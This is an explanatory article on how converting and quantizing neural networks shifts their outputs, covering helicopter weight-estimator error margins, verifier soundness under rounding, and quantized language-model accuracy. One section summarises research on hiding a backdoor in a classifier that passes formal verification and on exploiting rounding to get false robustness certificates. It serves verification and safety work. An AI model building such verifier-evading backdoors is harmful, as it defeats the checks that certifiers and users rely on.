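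The compatibility tests can catch some conversion faults, such as a number that overflows on the target processor. But a few such tests may miss a fault that makes the program misread one sign in 50.

The system also relies on two dissimilar networks to reach Level C, so that a mistake in training one is unlikely to appear in the other. But if the same converter and library produce both programs, a fault in either could affect both networks, just as a compiler fault could have affected all four channels at Sizewell B.

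The team could repair the argument with little new work because it already has the test images and the correct answers. It could run the same images through the compiled program on the target and compare each answer with the model's. If the target is too slow for the full set, the team could start with the images on which the model was least confident, as Rane did.

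## The Airbus Helicopters and ONERA experiment

A converted neural network rarely gives exactly the same outputs as the original, so engineers must decide how large a difference they can accept. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues calculate this limit from how far the original network's accuracy exceeds what is needed. They tried the method on two small networks for helicopters.

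The main network estimates a helicopter's weight. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, a follow-up by largely the same team, that helicopters have no onboard weight sensor. Operators rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and help predict when mechanical parts need replacing.

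An aircraft developer could avoid setting an error margin by repeating every test on the converted network. The developer could also work out exactly how the training software does its arithmetic and copy it, but Valot and colleagues consider this very costly, and the result would apply to only one version of the software. With an error margin, the developer only has to show that the outputs of the original and converted networks differ by no more than that margin.

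### From a formula to a processor

The trained model is the network as it runs in the training framework, here Keras. The model description lists the network's operations, the connections between them and the weights. It leaves out anything needed only for training, such as the learning rate. The target model, which EASA calls the inference model, is the network as it runs on the aircraft computer. It includes the processor, the compiler and their settings, because each can affect the result.

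Engineers build the target model from the model description, as in the draft standard ED-324. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which the two models can match. Take a single neuron with two inputs:

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

Level 0 is only this formula. Level 1 adds the number formats and what happens when a result doesn't fit. An 8-bit integer holds values from −128 to 127, so the description has to specify whether 127 + 1 wraps around to −128 or stays at 127.

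Level 2 fixes the order of every addition and multiplication, which can change a floating-point result. The neuron becomes four steps:

```
t1 = w1 * x1
t2 = w2 * x2
t3 = t1 + t2
y  = t3 + b
```

Level 2 also fixes how the program approximates functions such as the exponential.

Level 3 assigns these steps to the hardware. The compiler might merge the second and third steps into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps two significant decimal digits and calculates 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. With separate instructions, it rounds 1.21 to 1.2 and gets 0, but with the merged instruction it gets 0.01. Some processors also keep extra digits in their registers and drop them when a value moves to memory, so a result can depend on how many registers are free. If the two models match at level 3, their predictions are identical to the last bit.

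Matching at a higher level takes more work but leaves smaller differences between the models. The trained model then needs less accuracy in reserve.

### How much ONNX specifies

The team described the model in ONNX, a widely supported file format. An ONNX file contains the network's weights and a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication. Under the ONNX specification, every operator belongs to a numbered operator set, and the meaning of a stable operator must not change in later sets. A network is expected to give the same output for the same input, but the specification doesn't prescribe how a program should execute the graph. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) warns that the same ONNX network may give inconsistent results on different platforms.

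Valot and colleagues find that ONNX more or less reaches level 0, although some operator definitions lack critical details. It falls short of level 1 because it records the number formats but not what happens when a result is out of range. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) also points out that ONNX has no formal semantics, an exact mathematical definition of what each file computes. This matters for proofs as well because, as *TorchLean* (2026) notes, most verification tools read exported ONNX files and interpret the operators outside the training framework.

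A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is preparing a restricted version of ONNX for safety-critical systems. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and Critical Software, according to Critical Software's announcement *Dependable AI*. The group formed in 2024, and Roy and colleagues report that it had not announced a release date as of 2026.

*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a software collection that grew out of SONNX, shows what such definitions could look like. For an operator such as addition, it provides an explanation in words, a mathematical definition and examples. A formal specification defines the operator at two levels, one mathematical and one close to C code, with a proof that the lower level implements the higher one. The tools generate C code from the lower level. Critical Software suggests using this code as a trusted reference for testing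 faster implementations. Testers would still need a tolerance if the faster code adds numbers in a different order.

Valot and colleagues decided against using SONNX for their 2026 estimator. They object that its description format is not widely used by machine-learning developers and that its strict definitions rule out hardware-specific optimizations. This criticism comes partly from inside the project, since Valot co-authored a SONNX paper. In the conference talk *SONNX*, Jenn (2026) says the project aims to meet safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard, which would help with adoption. The loss of speed is harder to avoid, because a description that fixes the order of every addition prevents the compiler from choosing a faster order.

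*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) bases its precise description on a different format, NNEF, which it extends to cover how a network's work is divided and run in parallel. An engineer can then speed up the network in ways that demonstrably preserve its meaning.

### Deriving the error margin

Suppose a helicopter weighs 3,000 kg, the trained model estimates 3,100 kg and the target model estimates 3,110 kg. The target model's error can't exceed the trained model's error plus the difference between the two models, which is 100 + 10 here. This is the triangle inequality. Write f(x) for the true weight on flight x, f1(x) for the trained model's estimate and f2(x) for the target model's:

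|f2(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f1(x) − f(x)| + |f2(x) − f1(x)|

Now suppose the two models never differ by more than ε. The target model's largest error is then at most the trained model's largest error plus ε. If the designer allows a largest error of R, the error margin is what remains:

ε = R − (largest error of the trained model)

Averaging the triangle inequality over all the flights gives the same result for the mean absolute error:

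MAE of the target model ≤ MAE of the trained model + ε

The weight estimator's designer allows a mean absolute error of 0.07. The trained model has one of 0.053, which leaves a margin of 0.017.

These figures are apparently on a normalized scale rather than in kilograms. In the 2026 version of the estimator, 0 is the helicopter's operational empty weight and 1 is its maximum takeoff weight. If the 2025 figures use the same scale and those weights are 2,000 kg apart, the trained model is wrong by 106 kg on average and the margin is 34 kg.

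The designer also limits several other measures of error, and each has its own margin. These are some of them:

| Measure | Trained model | Limit | Error margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | At most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | At most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Bias (mean error, with its sign) | −0.017 | At most 0.03 in either direction | 0.012 |
| Mean squared error | 0.005 | At most 0.006 | 0.014 |
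| R² | 0.841 | At least 0.83 | 0.008 |

R² is the share of the variation in true weights that the model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always guesses the average weight scores 0. The trained model's R² is only 0.011 above the limit, the smallest margin of any measure. A target model that stays within 0.008 of the trained model should therefore meet all the limits.

This divides the work between two groups. Data scientists test the trained model against the true weights and pass on the value of ε. The engineers who build the target model then compare its outputs with the trained model's, without needing to know the true weights or the measures of error.

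### Eight number formats and two computers

Valot and colleagues tested two networks:

- The weight estimator is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence of measurements. It reads 20 values at each of 16 points in time and returns one number. The test set had 4,288 samples.
- The second network estimates loads on the aircraft. It has three ordinary layers, and its test set had 2,000 samples.

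Both networks used 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32) in training. The team exported them to ONNX and had to adjust the exported files because code generators support only some ONNX operators. None of the generators the team considered could handle the weight estimator's recurrent layers, so the team rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a design tool that generates C code. Comparing the finished program with the trained model also checks this manual step.

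The team ran the generated C code on an embedded PowerPC processor, with compiler optimization turned off. On an Intel server, they used a modified version of ONNX's own runtime to try other number formats. FP16 and BF16 are 16-bit floating-point formats, and INT16 to INT10 are integer formats with 16 to 10 bits. The table shows the largest difference from the trained model on any test sample:

| Version | Weight estimator (margin 0.008) | Load estimator (margin 0.015) |
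|---|---|---|
| FP64, server | 0.0000006, pass | Not reported |
| FP32, server | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| FP32, PowerPC | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| FP16, server | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| BF16, server | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| INT16, server | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| INT14, server | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| INT12, server | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| INT10, server | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

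On the PowerPC, the weight estimator's largest difference is more than 10,000 times smaller than its margin, so the FP32 conversion is safe by this test even if the margin is somewhat wrong. The 64-bit version also differs slightly from the trained model, because the trained model's outputs contain 32-bit rounding errors.

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 has 11 significant binary digits and BF16 has only 8. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so rounding one value there can use up half the weight estimator's margin.

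The lower-precision formats ran only on the server. The INT14 result for the weight estimator is good evidence that 14 bits are enough for this network, but a 14-bit program for the PowerPC would still need its own comparison.

### Why the R² margin is too generous

The triangle inequality guarantees the result for the largest error and the mean absolute error. The formula for squared errors, on which R² depends, does not give the same guarantee.

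Write δ for the trained model's error on one flight and d for the target model's deviation from the trained model. The target model's squared error is:

(δ + d)² = δ² + 2δd + d²

Averaged over all flights, δ² is the trained model's mean squared error, and d² adds at most ε². In their appendix, Valot and colleagues take the remaining term, the average of 2δd, to be at most 2ε times the size of the bias. This bound holds if the deviation is the same on every flight, but deviations can take either sign.

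Suppose the trained model's errors on two flights are +1 and −1. Its bias is 0 and its mean squared error is 1. If the target model's deviations are +0.1 and −0.1, its errors are +1.1 and −1.1, and its mean squared error is 1.21. The formula in the appendix gives an upper bound of 1.01.

In the worst case, every deviation makes an existing error larger. The average of 2δd is then 2ε times the mean absolute error, so a safe formula is:

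MSE of the target model ≤ MSE of the trained model + ε² + 2ε·MAE

For the weight estimator, the bias is 0.017 and the mean absolute error is 0.053. The published figures imply that the true weights have a variance of about 0.031. Multiplying this by the spare 0.011 of R² shows that the mean squared error may grow by about 0.00035. With the bias, the equation is

ε² + 2ε·0.017 = 0.00035

and ε comes to about 0.008, as published. With 0.053 in place of 0.017, ε is only about 0.003.

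FP32, INT16 and INT14 still pass comfortably with the smaller margin. FP16's largest measured difference is also about 0.003, so the rounded figures don't show whether it passes.

The weight estimator may still be as accurate in FP16 as its designer requires. Rounding deviations may well be unrelated to the trained model's errors, in which case most of the positive and negative products cancel out and the bias gives a reasonable estimate, though not a guarantee. For explained variance, a measure similar to R², the appendix makes the related assumption that the average deviation approaches zero as the number of samples grows. Deviations that average to zero must take both signs (unless they are all zero), which is exactly when the bias can understate the worst case.

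The team could settle the question for FP16 by calculating its R² directly, since it has the true weights for all 4,288 samples.

Valot and colleagues also mark BF16 and INT14 as failing for the load estimator, although the printed difference for both is 0.01, below the margin of 0.015. Normal rounding could hide a small excess over the margin, but it would be a strange coincidence for this to happen with both formats. Truncation would also explain the verdicts, since 0.019 would be printed as 0.01. Valot and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. If the formula uses the mean absolute error, this network's margin falls to about 0.003 and all the printed verdicts are correct, but this may be chance.

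### Checking flights outside the test set

Valot and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the margin on samples and did not prove it. The margin adds fairly little for the flights in the test set, because the team could calculate the target model's accuracy on them directly. It is more useful for other flights, where nobody knows the true weight. Engineers could run both models on thousands of hours of recorded flight data and look for any difference larger than ε.

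Ordinary flights may not reveal the largest rounding errors. A sum is more vulnerable when large positive and negative numbers almost cancel, which might happen only with an unusual combination of speed, altitude and engine power. The team used the test set for simplicity and suggests that future work could prove the margin or limit the probability of exceeding it, perhaps with specially chosen inputs. It also argues that IMP-08, EASA's objective for measuring the target model's performance, may be too limited for this purpose because it relies on the test set.

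### Identical outputs after all

For the 2026 version of the weight estimator, Valot and colleagues require the target model's output to be identical to the trained model's, which the team called "a quite hard constraint" in 2025. They assume that the software is Level C. They tested nine combinations of processor, compiler, settings and number format, and eight produced identical output on every sample in the test set.

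The ninth used FP32 on the PowerPC, and its compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single instructions. The outputs matched after a stricter compiler setting turned this off.

Redesigning the network probably made this easier. The standard recurrent layer uses a function with an exponential, which different math libraries may approximate differently. The new layer instead limits values to between 0 and 1, so the network needs only multiplication, addition and comparison. The team can retrain the network if this change makes it less accurate.

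Some of the matching versions use 16-bit integers. It isn't clear how these could reproduce a 32-bit model exactly, so the team presumably compared them with an integer version of the trained model. If so, the comparison doesn't cover the conversion from 32-bit numbers to integers, and the developer would need separate evidence for it.

When the outputs are identical, the developer doesn't need an error margin and the problem with R² doesn't arise. The trained model's mean absolute error on the test set is 1.9% of the maximum takeoff weight, below the limit of 3%, and the team applies this result to the target model without measuring the error again.

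The 2026 design also treats the weights as a parameter data item, the DO-178C category for files that change a program's behaviour but not its instructions. The team limits the overall size of the weights and uses a formal method to check that intermediate results stay within range. This helps show that the program can handle any permitted weights file, so the team can retrain the network without changing the code. But permitted weights could still give poor estimates, so the team has to repeat the accuracy tests for each retrained network.

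### Classes, boxes and text

The weight estimator returns a number, but many networks are classifiers, which score each class and pick the one with the highest score. If no score changes by more than ε, a class that leads by more than 2ε still wins. Suppose a sign reader's top two scores are 5.2 for "A1" and 4.9 for "A7". Deviations of up to 0.1 in each score can't change the answer, because they can reduce the lead of 0.3 only to 0.1.

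Valot and colleagues use this to find a margin for accuracy. They try various values of ε and calculate the lowest accuracy each could cause. For example, if a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 images right and 15 of those have a lead of 0.2 or less, a deviation of 0.1 could reduce its accuracy from 92% to 90.5% at worst. If the requirement is 90%, a margin of 0.1 is acceptable.

For a network that draws a box around a runway, the researchers calculate how far the box could shift. The usual score is the area shared by the drawn box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the network draws one 90 pixels square from the same corner, the score is 0.81. A deviation of 5 pixels could shrink the drawn box to 85 by 85 and reduce the score to about 0.72. If the designer counts only scores above 0.75 as detections, the target model could miss this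 runway.

A language model also chooses the next word by its score, so the same calculation works for a single word. In the earlier example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The underlying score for "know" was therefore about 0.125 higher, so a deviation of just over 0.06 in each score could change the word.

A long answer involves many such choices. If each word had one chance in 1,000 of changing, independently of the others, a 1,000-word answer would be identical only about 37% of the time. After the first change, the two models are working from different text, so comparing their scores no longer isolates the effect of the conversion. An engineer can avoid this by giving both models the trained model's answer and comparing their scores at every word. That shows where the target model would first choose a different word, but not what it would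 write after that.

For whole answers, the share of answers that change could replace the numerical margin. Suppose the trained model answers 92% of questions correctly and the requirement is 90%. If no more than 2% of the answers change, the target model still meets the requirement, even if every change turns a correct answer into a wrong one. This limit may be far too strict, since a conversion can also correct some wrong answers, as it did in Rane's 8-bit classifier.

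Counting changes is easy for multiple-choice questions and numerical answers. With free text, someone has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Counting changed words isn't a reliable test, because adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it.

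## Proofs about a neural network and the program that runs it

Airbus Helicopters and ONERA compared two versions of the weight estimator on 4,288 samples, but the versions could differ by more on some other flight. Neural-network verifiers are programs that try to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tested. However, any proof applies to a mathematical description of the network, and in most verifiers that description leaves out rounding.

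### What a verifier proves

The property proved about a neural network usually has the form "if the input lies in this region, the output stays within these limits". For an image classifier, the most common example is local robustness, which means that every image close enough to a given one gets the same class. If the image has 28 × 28 pixels and each may become up to two brightness levels lighter or darker, there are up to 5^784 permitted images, far too many to test.

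A verifier can calculate with ranges instead. For example, a neuron might multiply each of three inputs by 0.31, add the results and replace a negative total with zero (an operation called ReLU). If every input is between 0 and 1, the output must be between 0 and 0.93. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and continues to the end of the network.

Ranges can be too wide because they ignore how values are related. If two neurons always output the same number between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but ranges alone give −1 to 1. Researchers call a verifier that works this way sound but incomplete, because it should never prove something false but may fail to prove something true. A complete verifier also reaches an answer in every case, given enough time, usually by passing an exact description of the network to a solver. The best verifiers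 can prove robustness for networks with more than a million neurons, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

### One neuron before and after rounding

Suppose a neuron has three weights of 0.31, takes inputs no greater than 1, and must never output more than 1. Its largest possible output is 3 × 0.31 = 0.93, which proves the bound. If a quantizer then rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.2, the weights become 0.4, and the neuron outputs 1.2 when all three inputs are 1. The bound fails even though the quantizer worked correctly, moving no weight by more than 0.1.

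The proof is still valid, but only for the original neuron. Engineers need a separate argument to apply a proof to a different object. For seL4, that argument was the second proof, which connected the C code to the binary.

If this neuron's permitted weights are a distance s apart, rounding moves each of its three weights by at most s/2. No input exceeds 1, so the output moves by at most 3s/2. The original proof left 0.07 to spare. With s = 0.2, the output could move by 0.3, which is more than that. With s = 0.04, it could move by only 0.06, so the bound still holds. In that case the weights become 0.32 and the largest output is 0.96. This error margin is like the helicopter team's, except that it holds for every input in the region.

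Rounding during the calculation can also break a property, even if the weights stay the same. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to a neuron's total:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit arithmetic, it can:

1. For x = 15, the result is 15/16, or exactly 0.9375.
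2. For x = 15.00000286, the program first adds 1. The sum lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers and rounds up to 16.00000381.
3. The program now divides by a number that is slightly too large and gets 0.93749994, which is less than 0.9375.

The difference is tiny and would rarely matter by itself, but a proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing doesn't apply to the 32-bit program.

### Verifiers that gave the wrong answer

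Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that developers have to account for rounding in both the network's execution and the verifier's own calculations. A verifier can handle its own rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

That does not solve the problem for the network. In the earlier example, a verifier could correctly prove that (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 equals 1, while the 32-bit program returns 0. Since the program's result depends on the order of operations, a proof about the deployed program has to cover the order it uses, or every order it might use.

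In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a question about a network into an optimization problem. They designed a very small network whose output changes within the permitted inputs, then used MIPVerify to check whether it could change. MIPVerify wrongly reported that it could not, with each of three solvers and for all 8,500 combinations of settings. Using the same number format for the network and the verifier would not necessarily prevent this error, because the two can still add numbers in different orders.

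Zombori and colleagues also used such a network to hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier passed verification as before, but a particular pattern in an image could change its behavior. Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, though they suspected that other attacks were possible.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that a verifier can also be wrong about networks that were not built to deceive it. Jia and Rinard trained classifiers of digits and small color photographs to resist small changes to the images, and ran them with several implementations from the PyTorch framework. They found pairs of similar images that the running network put in different classes, although the verifier MIPVerify had ruled this out. They had first adjusted the brightness of the images, presumably to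 bring them close to the limit of what MIPVerify would approve. They also obtained wrong results from CROWN, an incomplete verifier, but for that they had to choose the network's structure or weights.

### How much rounding matters in practice

A complete verifier calculates exactly how far an input can move before the answer changes, so it leaves no margin for rounding errors. Murray investigated whether a more cautious method would be safe, using a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes.

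Suppose the winning class leads by 0.50 and the lead can shrink by at most 1.5 for each unit of distance from the original image. Within a distance of 0.3, it can shrink by at most 0.45, so the answer can't change. The real change is usually smaller than this limit. The program Murray tested is formally verified and does its own calculations in exact fractions.

It still issued false certificates for all three of the 32-bit image classifiers Murray examined, but the images in each pair were only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 apart, too close to matter in practice. At the distances normally used to evaluate these classifiers, such as 0.3 for the digits, he searched for certified test images whose answer could change and found none. When he ran the same classifiers in 16-bit arithmetic, the false certificates appeared at distances of roughly 0.0004 to 0.009, which are closer to the distances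 that matter.

Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger, while the network stayed almost the same in exact arithmetic. The digit classifier still got 98.33% of the test images right, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and Murray's search refuted 24 of these certificates. For the classifier of color photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These counts are minimums because the search could miss some false certificates.

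Rounding probably poses little risk to a developer who uses this method on a 32-bit network they trained in the normal way. A regulator who receives weights from someone else can't assume the risk is small, because the altered networks were about as accurate as the originals and the certifier could not tell them apart.

Murray adds an allowance for rounding. If rounding could reduce the lead in the example by 0.06, the new certifier would require a lead of more than 0.51 and reject the certificate. It took milliseconds per input, rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and rejected few valid ones except on the color photographs. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. The certifier he ran is a separate Python program without such a proof, so its users also have to trust that it implements the theory correctly.

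### Verifying the C code

Developers can also convert a network to C and check the code with a general program verifier. Such verifiers already model 32-bit numbers as a processor stores them.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports a test of eight such tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 problems ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property to be checked holds in 450 of the problems and fails in 462. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest.

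| Type of problem | Number of problems | Average correct | Average wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions, such as SoftSign | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions, such as the exponential | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Four families of networks made for the benchmark | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Networks that control a vehicle or other device | 296 | 3% | 0% |
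| Networks that estimate probability densities | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The single layers had at most ten inputs. The control networks had two layers of 64 to 256 neurons, and only the tool CBMC solved any of their problems (80 of 296). CBMC also solved the most problems overall, 371, but it reported errors in 121 programs that had none. Such false alarms waste engineers' time. Another tool, PeSCo, made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten faulty programs safe.

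ESBMC solved 162 problems with no wrong answers. The researchers all help to develop ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified, with its settings from a public competition. Some versions have been less reliable. Those from 2022 and 2023 contained a faulty proof method, which the developers discovered only when they released the first edition of the benchmark. Fixing the tool reduced its wrong answers on the new benchmark from 295 to zero. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none wrong.

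Some of the benchmark's answers depend on real-number verifiers, because its control and probability networks come from a competition for such tools. Where the tools had found an input that broke a property, the researchers ran the C program on it to check. They removed two of these 208 problems because none of the inputs the tools had found broke the property in C. They had no similar check for the 125 properties that the tools had reported as true, so a few of these may be false for the C code.

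Mathematical functions also cause trouble because C libraries can return slightly different results for the same exponential. When the researchers supplied one library's code, CBMC and another tool, Pinaka, almost stopped giving wrong answers on problems with such functions, but most of the answers from PeSCo and CPAChecker on these problems were then wrong.

As with any proof about source code, the developer still has to show that the compiler preserved the property. Networks that run on GPUs are further from plain C because they usually rely on the chip maker's own routines for the long sums.

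### Exact arithmetic for quantized networks

Quantization can make the question easier to state. If a network stores its weights and intermediate values as integers, adding them in a different order gives the same sum, provided that no intermediate total overflows. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, analyze networks in which each hidden layer does the following:

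1. It multiplies its integer inputs by integer weights and adds the results.
2. It rescales the total by a power of two.
3. It rounds to the nearest integer and keeps the result within a fixed range.

With a range of 0 to 255, a rescaled total of 4.6 becomes 5, −3 becomes 0 and 300 becomes 255. A verifier and the program on the aircraft can both use exactly these rules. A format that rescales with floating-point numbers loses some of this advantage, because the verifier again has to account for how the program rounds them.

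A proof can be hard to find even when the rules are exact. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić argued in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) that verifying quantized networks is harder in theory than verifying networks with real numbers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) that quantization isn't the reason for the added difficulty.

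For simple limits such as "the output is at most 1", both problems are NP-complete. Running the network on an input that breaks the limit quickly confirms the violation, but no known method always finds such an input quickly. The stronger result, PSPACE-hardness, applies when the property can refer to individual bits and the number of bits is part of the problem statement. Writing "1,000,000 bits" takes only a few characters, but each number in the network then needs a million bits. The result has little bearing on a chip that always uses eight bits.

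Two problems in the same class can take very different amounts of time to solve. A ReLU neuron changes its rule at one point, where the total crosses zero. An 8-bit neuron with outputs from 0 to 255 has 255 steps, and an exact solver may have to consider many of them. Debbas and colleagues note that exact methods for quantized networks require a lot of computation and scale poorly.

They therefore use an approximation. If a neuron's total lies between 2.3 and 4.1, the rounded output is 2, 3 or 4. Instead of handling these three cases separately, their method requires only that the output lie between 2 and 4 and within 0.5 of the total. It describes the possible values with a zonotope, a shape that can represent uncertainty shared by several neurons. Suppose two identical neurons have this total, and a later neuron subtracts one output from the other. The true result is 0, but ranges alone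 give −2 to 2. With zonotopes, the shared uncertainty in the totals cancels, but each neuron keeps its own rounding error of up to 0.5, so the result is −1 to 1.

The method gives an upper limit on how far the quantized network's output can be from the original's. Debbas and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons each. For the two smallest input regions, their more precise version gave limits that were on average about 70 to 85% narrower than those of the existing QEBVerif symbolic analysis, and took 65 to 80% less time. QEBVerif gave narrower limits for larger regions. A simpler version of the new method was almost 300 times faster than QEBVerif on average. These networks are useful but very small. Because the largest gains are for small regions, an engineer would need many separate proofs to cover a whole flight.

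If the three layers of the helicopter team's load estimator use ReLU, the zonotope method could help prove that the estimator stays within its error margin. The method doesn't apply directly to the recurrent weight estimator. The developer would also have to allow for rounding in the trained model, because Debbas and colleagues treat the original network as exact.

For compiled GPU programs, statistical checks are easier to apply than proofs. *ProCerDCL* (2026) runs the compiled program on random variations of an input and estimates, with a stated level of confidence, how robust its answer is. On two 8-bit programs compiled by NVIDIA's TensorRT, it reached a conclusion for 100 and 99 of 100 inputs. The check runs the converted program itself, so nobody has to show that the conversion preserved the network's properties. But deliberate attacks on the same two programs succeeded for 55.3% and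 65.3% of 300 inputs. Random sampling can easily miss the rare variations that an attacker looks for, which a proof of robustness would have to rule out.

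## Quantized language models

Language models are far larger than most networks anyone has verified, so developers rely mainly on test scores. They often measure these on a 16-bit checkpoint, while many people run an 8-bit or 4-bit copy. An average score usually carries over well to an 8-bit copy. The evidence that it carries over to a 4-bit copy is weaker, and the evidence that quantization preserves particular answers, refusals and the deletion of knowledge is weaker still.

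### Average scores

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They compared the 16-bit originals with three kinds of copy. FP8 and INT8 use 8 bits for both weights and activations, as floating-point numbers or integers. INT4 uses 4 bits for the weights and leaves the activations at 16. The table shows how much of the original's average score each copy kept:

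| Model and tests | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, harder academic tests | 101.2% | 101.5% | 96.1% |
| Llama 70B, harder academic tests | 100.0% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Llama 405B, harder academic tests | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Llama 70B reasoning model, mathematics and science | 100.3% | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, mathematics and science | 100.3% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

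The figures above 100% are probably noise. On one set of science questions, for example, where guessing scores about 0, the 8B original got 3.7 and its FP8 copy 5.7. Quantization reduces accuracy slightly but allows a model to run on far fewer GPUs. The 405B model ran on 16 GPUs in its original form and on four as INT4.

These results come from careful conversions. An earlier study had found that an INT8 copy of the 405B model scored 10 points below the FP8 copy, and Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.7 by tuning the conversion. They also compared GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods that use calibration data to choose the rounded weights. On chat and coding tasks, the original 8B model averaged 53.7, the GPTQ copy 52.3 and the AWQ copy 49.4, although both copies use 4 bits. One of the researchers who made this comparison also helped develop GPTQ. A label such as "4-bit" is therefore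 a poor guide to a file's quality.

Later work mostly agrees with earlier findings on 8-bit quantization. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) covers newer formats in which small blocks of numbers share a scale, and reports no accuracy loss at 8 bits but a noticeable loss at 4. The 4-bit formats are improving. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) describes two techniques that narrow the accuracy gap between two of them, MXFP4 and NVFP4, from 10% to under 1% on average.

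Small reasoning models are still especially vulnerable to quantization. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost more than 4 points on competition mathematics when quantized to 4 bits, while most of a 30-billion-parameter model's losses on reasoning tasks were smaller.

### Long documents and other languages

An average over standard benchmarks can miss losses on the tasks a model is used for. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on tasks with inputs of more than 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and on tasks that required long written answers. The 8-bit copies lost about 0.8% of their accuracy on average, but some 4-bit copies lost up to 59% on long inputs. Losses tended to be worse when the input was not in English.

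Kurtić and colleagues had found that their quantized copies kept at least 98% of the original's score on a long-document test. They used different conversions and tasks. Their score is an average over inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, so good results on the shorter inputs may have hidden losses on the longest. They did not test other languages, which they list as a limitation.

*Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) measures how the effect of 3-bit quantization varies by language, using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.35 in English, 3.04 in Japanese and 4.37 in Arabic. An English benchmark would therefore greatly understate how much worse the quantized model is in Arabic.

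A quantized copy with more bits doesn't always perform better. In *OWL* (2025), a study of how well models recall passages from novels, an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 25 points on unfamiliar translated passages, while the 4-bit copy often matched the original. This result is unusual, but a developer who tested only the original and the 4-bit copy could easily have assumed that the 8-bit copy was fine.

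### Flips

Even on the same benchmark, a steady score can hide changed answers, as it did for Rane's 8-bit image classifier. Suppose a model chooses between classes A and B by multiplying two inputs by two weights and adding the results. Both inputs are 1, and a quantizer rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.2:

| | Original weights | Score | Rounded weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
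| Class A | 0.47 and 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Class B | 0.51 and 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.0 |

Suppose the original model answers A to a multiple-choice question and the quantized model answers B. The quantized model loses a point if A is correct and gains one if B is correct. Over a whole benchmark, these gains and losses can nearly cancel, so the two models can have similar scores despite giving different answers.

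*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counted such flips in language models, but only those between right and wrong answers. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. On multiple-choice questions, including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the number of flips by 20 to 40%.

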